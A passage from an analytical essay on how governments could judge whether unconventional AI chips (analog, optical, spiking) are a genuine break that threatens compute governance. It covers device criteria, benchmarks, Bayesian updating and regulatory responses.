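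Better algorithms also weaken training thresholds more than an efficient chip would. If an algorithm matches the result of a 10^26-operation run with 10^24 operations, the new run falls below both the Californian and the European thresholds, and the developer can do it on 330 ordinary H100s.

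## Evidence that would show a genuine break

If someone demonstrated a convincing unconventional chip, governments would probably have two years or more before it reached volume production. They could use that time only if they could tell a convincing prototype from the many that lead nowhere. The evidence would need to show a genuine break, meaning a large and lasting advantage on complete frontier workloads, in a chip that customers can buy in volume. Engineers were sorting promising devices from dead ends long before AI chips existed, and some of their tests are still useful.

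### What makes a good computing device

In 1985 Robert Keyes of IBM published a list of properties that a device needs to be usable in large computers. Spencer (1986), in *computer devices*, summarized the list for an early internet discussion group. Keyes's starting point was that every circuit degrades its signals. If each stage passes on 90 percent of its signal, a signal of 1 falls to 0.35 after ten stages. A digital circuit prevents this by treating 0.9 as a 1 and sending a fresh 1 to the next stage. This requires amplification, with enough gain that small differences between mass-produced devices don't matter.

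| Requirement | Meaning | Does it apply to analog and optical AI chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass fabrication | A factory can put thousands of devices or more on one chip | Yes |
| Tolerance | The chip works even though its devices vary, age and warm up | Yes, but neural networks forgive some errors |
| Restoration and gain | Circuits clean up and strengthen signals regularly | Partly; data converters usually do this between arrays |
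| Isolation | A device's output does not disturb its input | Yes |
| Fan-out and fan-in | One output can drive several inputs, and one device can accept several | Yes |
| Two-way switching | A device can switch back without a separate reset | Mainly in training, which keeps changing the weights |
| Inversion | A device can turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1 | No, but the chip has to handle negative weights |
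| Speed, size and power | The device competes with transistors | Yes, for the complete system |

Keyes distrusted designs that add up signals and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose a circuit should respond only when all three of its inputs are 1, so its designer sets the threshold at 2.5. If each input arrives 20 percent too weak, the total is 2.4 and the circuit fails to respond. An analog array also depends on accurate sums, so it has the same weakness. However, one slightly wrong sum among thousands rarely changes a neural network's final answer.

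Miller (2010), in *Are optical transistors the logical next step?*, adapted the list to optical devices. He added that each stage has to produce light of the right wavelength and shape for the next one, that devices shouldn't need very precise adjustment, and that light lost along the way shouldn't change a signal's meaning. In his judgment, nearly all proposals for optical logic failed most of the criteria, and only one device had apparently met them well enough for large systems. *Molecular Electronics* similarly found that among electrical devices, only relays, vacuum tubes and transistors had combined high gain, fan-out and isolation.

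A mismatch between input and output adds a lot of overhead because it recurs at every stage. *Nanomagnetic Boolean Logic* (2021) gives the example of a device that takes in a voltage and puts out light, so every input that follows needs a converter. A photonic processor that returns to electrical signals after each layer of a network has a milder form of the same problem.

These criteria have a good record. In 1985 Keyes found serious faults in tunnel diodes, superconducting switches and optical logic, and none of them has replaced silicon in ordinary computers. In 2010 Miller argued that light would compete with copper wires much more easily than with transistors. In 2025 Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* presented a photonic processor as research for the future and said the company was "fully committed" to connecting chips.

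Keyes's criteria were written for digital logic, and *The physics of optical computing* (McMahon, 2023) explains that most current optical designs don't attempt digital logic. They are special-purpose analog machines for tasks that can tolerate some error. Analog computers rarely achieve more than 10 bits of precision, but neural networks can often run with fewer than 8. Optical designs can also isolate inputs better than electrical arrays, where current can flow backward into other inputs. A digital spiking chip such as Loihi 2 meets Keyes's criteria automatically because it is made of ordinary transistors.

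An analog chip can fail the tests for restoration and inversion and still be useful. It is a worse sign if the chip works only with perfectly matched devices, or must convert its signals to digital after every few operations.

### Landauer's disclaimer

Rolf Landauer, a colleague of Keyes, thought researchers assessed new devices badly. In his 1989 opinion article *Can We Switch by Control of Quantum Mechanical Transmission?*, he compared a good switch to a faucet, which closes when someone turns it far enough and needs no exact adjustment. He listed technologies that had come and gone, including tunnel diodes and logic circuits that ran on fluids. In many such cases, he wrote, critics had understood the flaws early and nobody had listened.

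He blamed incentives. People who need funding write papers and organize workshops, while skeptics get few citations or invitations. When a field gives up on an idea, nobody has a reason to write its "technical obituary". Landauer (1996) repeated the complaint, with optical logic and quantum computing among his examples.

As a remedy, he wrote a candid disclaimer for quantum computing proposals. The disclaimer, which *Prospects for quantum computing* (2014) quotes in full, says that the scheme relies on speculative technology, ignores some sources of "noise, unreliability and manufacturing error", and "probably will not work".

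Skeptics can be wrong too. Preskill's *Quantum Computing* described new procedures that would let a quantum computer work reliably despite noise in its individual operations. These procedures answered part of Landauer's objection in theory, though engineers still had to build the machine. In his 1989 article, Landauer also listed neural networks among the ideas whose advocates sometimes got carried away. That was a fair criticism of the neural chips of the time, but neural networks later became the basis of modern AI.

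In a useful disclaimer for an AI chip, the company would state which parts it measured and which it simulated, what the energy figure leaves out, how accurate the results were, and which chip, model and precision it used for comparison.

### From a simulation to volume production

Evidence for a new chip gets stronger as it excludes more of the ways in which the claim could fail.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What remains uncertain |
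|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | The method fails even in theory | Real noise, defects and energy use |
| 2. Measured array | The physical device doesn't behave as expected | Converters, memory and control circuits |
| 3. Complete chip | Losses elsewhere on the chip erase the saving | Accuracy on useful models |
| 4. Full model at matched accuracy | The gain comes from an easy task or worse answers | Whether the comparison was fair |
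| 5. Independent benchmark against current accelerators | The gain comes from an old GPU or selective accounting | Training, price and reliability |
| 6. Training of a large model | The chip can only run finished models | Cost and day-to-day operation |
| 7. Repeat orders from a frontier developer | Serious problems appear once a customer uses it | Whether supply can grow |
| 8. Volume production | Factories can't make it reliably or cheaply | How long the lead lasts |

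The order is approximate. Google's first TPU ran only models that had already been trained, yet Google deployed it widely, so a chip can reach the last two steps without being used for training.

A simulation is only as reliable as its assumptions about noise. McMahon cites one in which a network with 60 optical layers was as accurate as an 8-bit digital version, but he cautions that optical experiments have to confirm such predictions.

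In *Hardware-aware lightweight photonic spiking neural network for pattern classification*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built and measured two photonic chips, one that multiplies by making beams of light interfere and another with 16 lasers that emit pulses. The chips ran an entire layer of a small network and worked with software to classify images. The system recognized 90 percent of handwritten digits, a task on which software passed 99 percent more than two decades ago. The first chip reached 1.39 TOPS per watt and the second 0.99, compared with a listed peak of 5.65 for Nvidia's H100. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge a "significant scale gap" between photonic chips and neural networks. Their experiment is good evidence that the parts work, but it doesn't support the idea that such chips will soon beat GPUs.

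Some optical companies have working processors. According to *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*, a June 2026 company announcement on Photonics Online, the German firm Q.ANT ran a recurrent network and a type of model used to generate images on its second-generation chip. This shows the hardware can handle more than a single multiplication. To support a claim about energy, the company would also need to measure joules per result for the whole machine and show that a GPU producing equally good results used more.

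Comparing chips at matched accuracy matters because easy tasks hide the main weakness of analog chips, which is limited precision. Rekhi, Zimmer and colleagues noted in *Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling for Deep Learning Inference* that earlier analog work had concentrated on small networks and datasets, which can stay accurate with only 2 bits of precision. A chip can do very well on such a task and fail on a model that needs 6 or 8 bits.

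Training a large model on the chip would be much stronger evidence than running one. The chip would have to record tiny changes to the weights, withstand constant rewriting and exchange data with thousands of other chips for weeks. A developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run also has good reason to check first that the hardware works.

A second, larger order from a frontier developer is stronger evidence than a first. A large AI company can afford to buy a few chips as an experiment or to press Nvidia to lower its prices. OpenAI's letter of intent with Rain AI didn't even lead to a purchase. A larger repeat order means the customer has used the chips, paid for the software work and still wants more.

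### Can standard benchmarks test these chips?

MLPerf, the main industry benchmark, is open to unusual designs. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes rules intended to make results comparable across "wildly differing architectures". The *Submission Guidelines* from MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, allow results from any hardware and mention past entries from machines as small as a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer.

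MLPerf has two main divisions. In the closed division, everyone starts from the same trained network and may convert it to another number format, but may not retrain it. David Kanter, who helped lead the inference benchmark, told The Next Platform in 2019 that retraining was restricted because a large company that was good at it could regain lost accuracy and use the margin to run faster at lower precision. The restriction puts analog chips at a disadvantage because they often depend on retraining to tolerate noise. In the open division, companies may retrain the network or replace the parts that don't suit their chip. An open-division entry can still show how well an analog chip performs a task, but it is harder to compare with a GPU's closed-division result.

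At least one unconventional design, though a digital one, has been entered in the MLPerf Inference benchmark. *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (insideHPC, 2024) lists Untether AI among the companies taking part for the first time. The leading efficiency claims for analog, oscillator and neuromorphic chips rest on other evidence. Mythic cites internal benchmarks, Unconventional AI cites a projection, and IBM cites its own test of NorthPole.

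Kanter (2026), in *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0*, counted a record 24 organizations and five newly available processors in the April round. But The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) warns that the results are only partly comparable, because Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different systems, models and scenarios. A chip's absence from MLPerf doesn't prove that it is bad. The TPU is one of the most successful AI chips in the world, but Google did not enter its current version in that round, according to Kim in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

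A company can also run the test privately. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require it to call such a score "unverified", so readers can look for that word in an announcement.

*NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark for brain-inspired computing with two tracks. One measures algorithms independently of the hardware, often by running them on ordinary processors, so a good score there doesn't show how a chip performs. The other measures complete systems, including the work of preparing the data, which conventional benchmarks often leave out. Including this work matters for spiking chips because ordinary sound or images have to be turned into pulses first.

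Unconventional chips have already taken part in NeuroBench's system track. Its first version has two tasks:

- Classifying one-second recordings as an airport, street traffic, a bus or a park. Yik and colleagues compared Xylo, a spiking chip, with a small Arduino computer.
- Choosing the largest possible set of points in a network such that no two are directly connected. They compared Loihi 2 with an ordinary processor.

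Neither task involves a language model or a current AI accelerator. NeuroBench also sets no minimum accuracy and lets each team choose its own model, so readers have to compare accuracy and energy together. NeuroBench works well for choosing a hearing aid chip, but a chip could lead both rankings and still be useless for frontier AI. For now, a convincing test of an unconventional chip would combine NeuroBench's whole-system measurements with MLPerf's large models and minimum accuracy requirements.

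### Why some impressive news is weak evidence

News is weak evidence for a claim if it would be almost as common when the claim was false. Large funding rounds are an example, because investors can rationally back a company they expect to fail. If they expect a success to return 50 times their investment, a 5 percent chance of success can justify investing. Investors backed Rain, Graphcore and Luminous's optical processor, and Unconventional AI raised $475 million before it had reported a test chip.

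Peak TOPS per watt has a similar weakness because a chip can have a high peak even if the complete system is inefficient. In a nearly complete system, IBM's speech chip reached only about a third of its array's peak efficiency.

A new chip can look like an advance only because it is compared with an old GPU. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, a new chip 7.5 times as efficient as Nvidia's A100 of 2020 would only match the leading chips of 2026.

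A headline can also mislead readers about which part of a computer produced a large speedup. *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) describes a Peking University system that uses light to link standard electronic chips and relies on specific algorithms. The electronic chips still do the arithmetic, so the result is little evidence that optical processors can replace them.

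### One update with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide how much a new result should change a reader's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

The record of past challengers suggested a starting probability of 4.5 percent, or odds of 1 to 21, that a new one would win a lasting share of AI computing. Suppose a team then reports a large gain on a full model, and such a report is ten times as likely from a chip that will succeed as from one that won't. The new odds are 10 to 21:

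10 / (10 + 21) = 0.32, or about 32 percent

Of 2,200 challengers, 100 would succeed and 2,100 would not. If half of the successful chips and 5 percent of the others produced such a report, 50 reports would come from chips that went on to succeed and 105 from chips that did not. Only about 32 percent of the reports would correctly indicate success.

If an independent laboratory then obtained a result that was also ten times as likely from a successful chip as from an unsuccessful one, the odds would rise to 100 to 21, or about 83 percent. A second result from the original team would add much less, because the same mistake could affect both of its results. If the team forgot to count the converters' energy the first time, it will probably forget again. Suppose the team would repeat its good result 90 percent of the time if the chip will succeed and 60 percent of the time if it won't. The second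 result would then be only 1.5 times as likely from a successful chip, and the odds would rise to 15 to 21, or about 42 percent.

The factor of ten is a judgment, and Landauer's complaint is a reason to keep such factors low. If teams publish their good results but not their bad ones, a published success is weaker evidence than it appears. A genuine break is also less likely to begin with than a lasting share of the market. For a reader who starts at 1 percent, the first report raises the probability of a break only to about 9 percent.

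### Signs that governance is losing its grip

A chip can be a genuine break and leave compute governance intact, for instance if TSMC makes it for known customers. It can also weaken governance without being especially efficient. Governments therefore need to watch for a separate set of signs:

- Production outside controlled supply chains. A few working samples mean little. Regular shipments of a chip made in older factories, with memory from uncontrolled suppliers, would mean much more. Analysts can open a finished chip to see how the manufacturer made it.
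- Access for actors who now face restrictions. The best sign would be that such companies moved their main work to the new chip and stopped paying extra for smuggled or rented GPUs. As long as they keep paying, they probably don't consider the alternative good enough.
- Small installations doing frontier work. An example would be a site of a few hundred kilowatts that trained a model comparable to the leading ones. Better algorithms could produce the same result on GPUs, so inspectors would have to find out how many operations the training took.
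- A chip that the legal metrics cannot score. This becomes serious when a chip with no clear total processing performance (TPP), the score in US export controls, matches a restricted GPU on real work. A slow chip with an undefined score is only a paperwork problem.

### Weighing false alarms against a missed break

Missing a real break could do serious harm, because governments can't easily recover chips that companies have already shipped. False alarms are harmful too, because controls on a harmless chip would burden exporters and could drive a promising company abroad. A false alarm could also lead governments to abandon useful rules for GPUs because they believed a new chip had made them pointless.

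How much evidence a government needs depends on the cost of its response. If a response costs C and prevents a loss of L when the break is real, it is worthwhile when the probability p satisfies

p > C / L

If early action would prevent $500 million of harm, a $5 million testing program is worthwhile at any probability above 1 percent, so a government could justify it even at the starting estimate of 4.5 percent. Export controls that cost companies $200 million would require a probability above 40 percent. One report from one team would not justify them, but an independent confirmation would. These dollar amounts are illustrative, and nobody can estimate the harm from weaker governance precisely.

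Waiting six months for a better measurement also does very little harm while a chip exists only as a simulation or a laboratory sample. Once a factory is preparing to make millions, the same delay could be decisive.

### What regulators could do early

A yearly review would probably give regulators at least one chance to act between a prototype and volume production. They could decide in advance how to respond to each kind of evidence, which would make it harder for a dramatic headline or a company's lobbying to set the schedule. For example, they might request a test chip after a full model runs at matched accuracy, draft new legal wording after an independent benchmark, and put that wording into force after customers place repeat orders.

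Regulators could also score unfamiliar chips by the work they deliver:

delivered score = TPP of a reference GPU × (new chip's output per second / reference GPU's output per second)

Both chips would run the same model with the same accuracy. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a chip that produced half as many tokens per second would score 7,916, well above the main US threshold of 4,800. Nobody would have to decide how many bits an analog signal has or how many operations a pulse performs. Energy per result, the measure Kashif and colleagues favor, would be less useful for export controls because a chip can use very little energy per result and still produce few results.

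The main weakness of a delivered score is that a company facing a licensing threshold would want its chip to look slow, whereas companies that enter MLPerf want theirs to look fast. Better software could also make a chip much faster after the test. Regulators could reduce both problems by using the highest of the tested score, the theoretical score and the performance the company advertises. A startup that promised 100 times the output of a GPU would then have to accept a matching score or correct its advertising.

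To run such tests, regulators need chips before they go on general sale. Governments that fund new hardware could make early access a condition of their grants, and could offer confidential testing to other companies. A small laboratory could run a standard language model on the new chip and on a current GPU, and measure the power each draws at the wall socket, with one user and with many. Chinese companies would have little reason to cooperate with an American laboratory, so the first reliable measurements of their chips might have to wait until someone could buy one.
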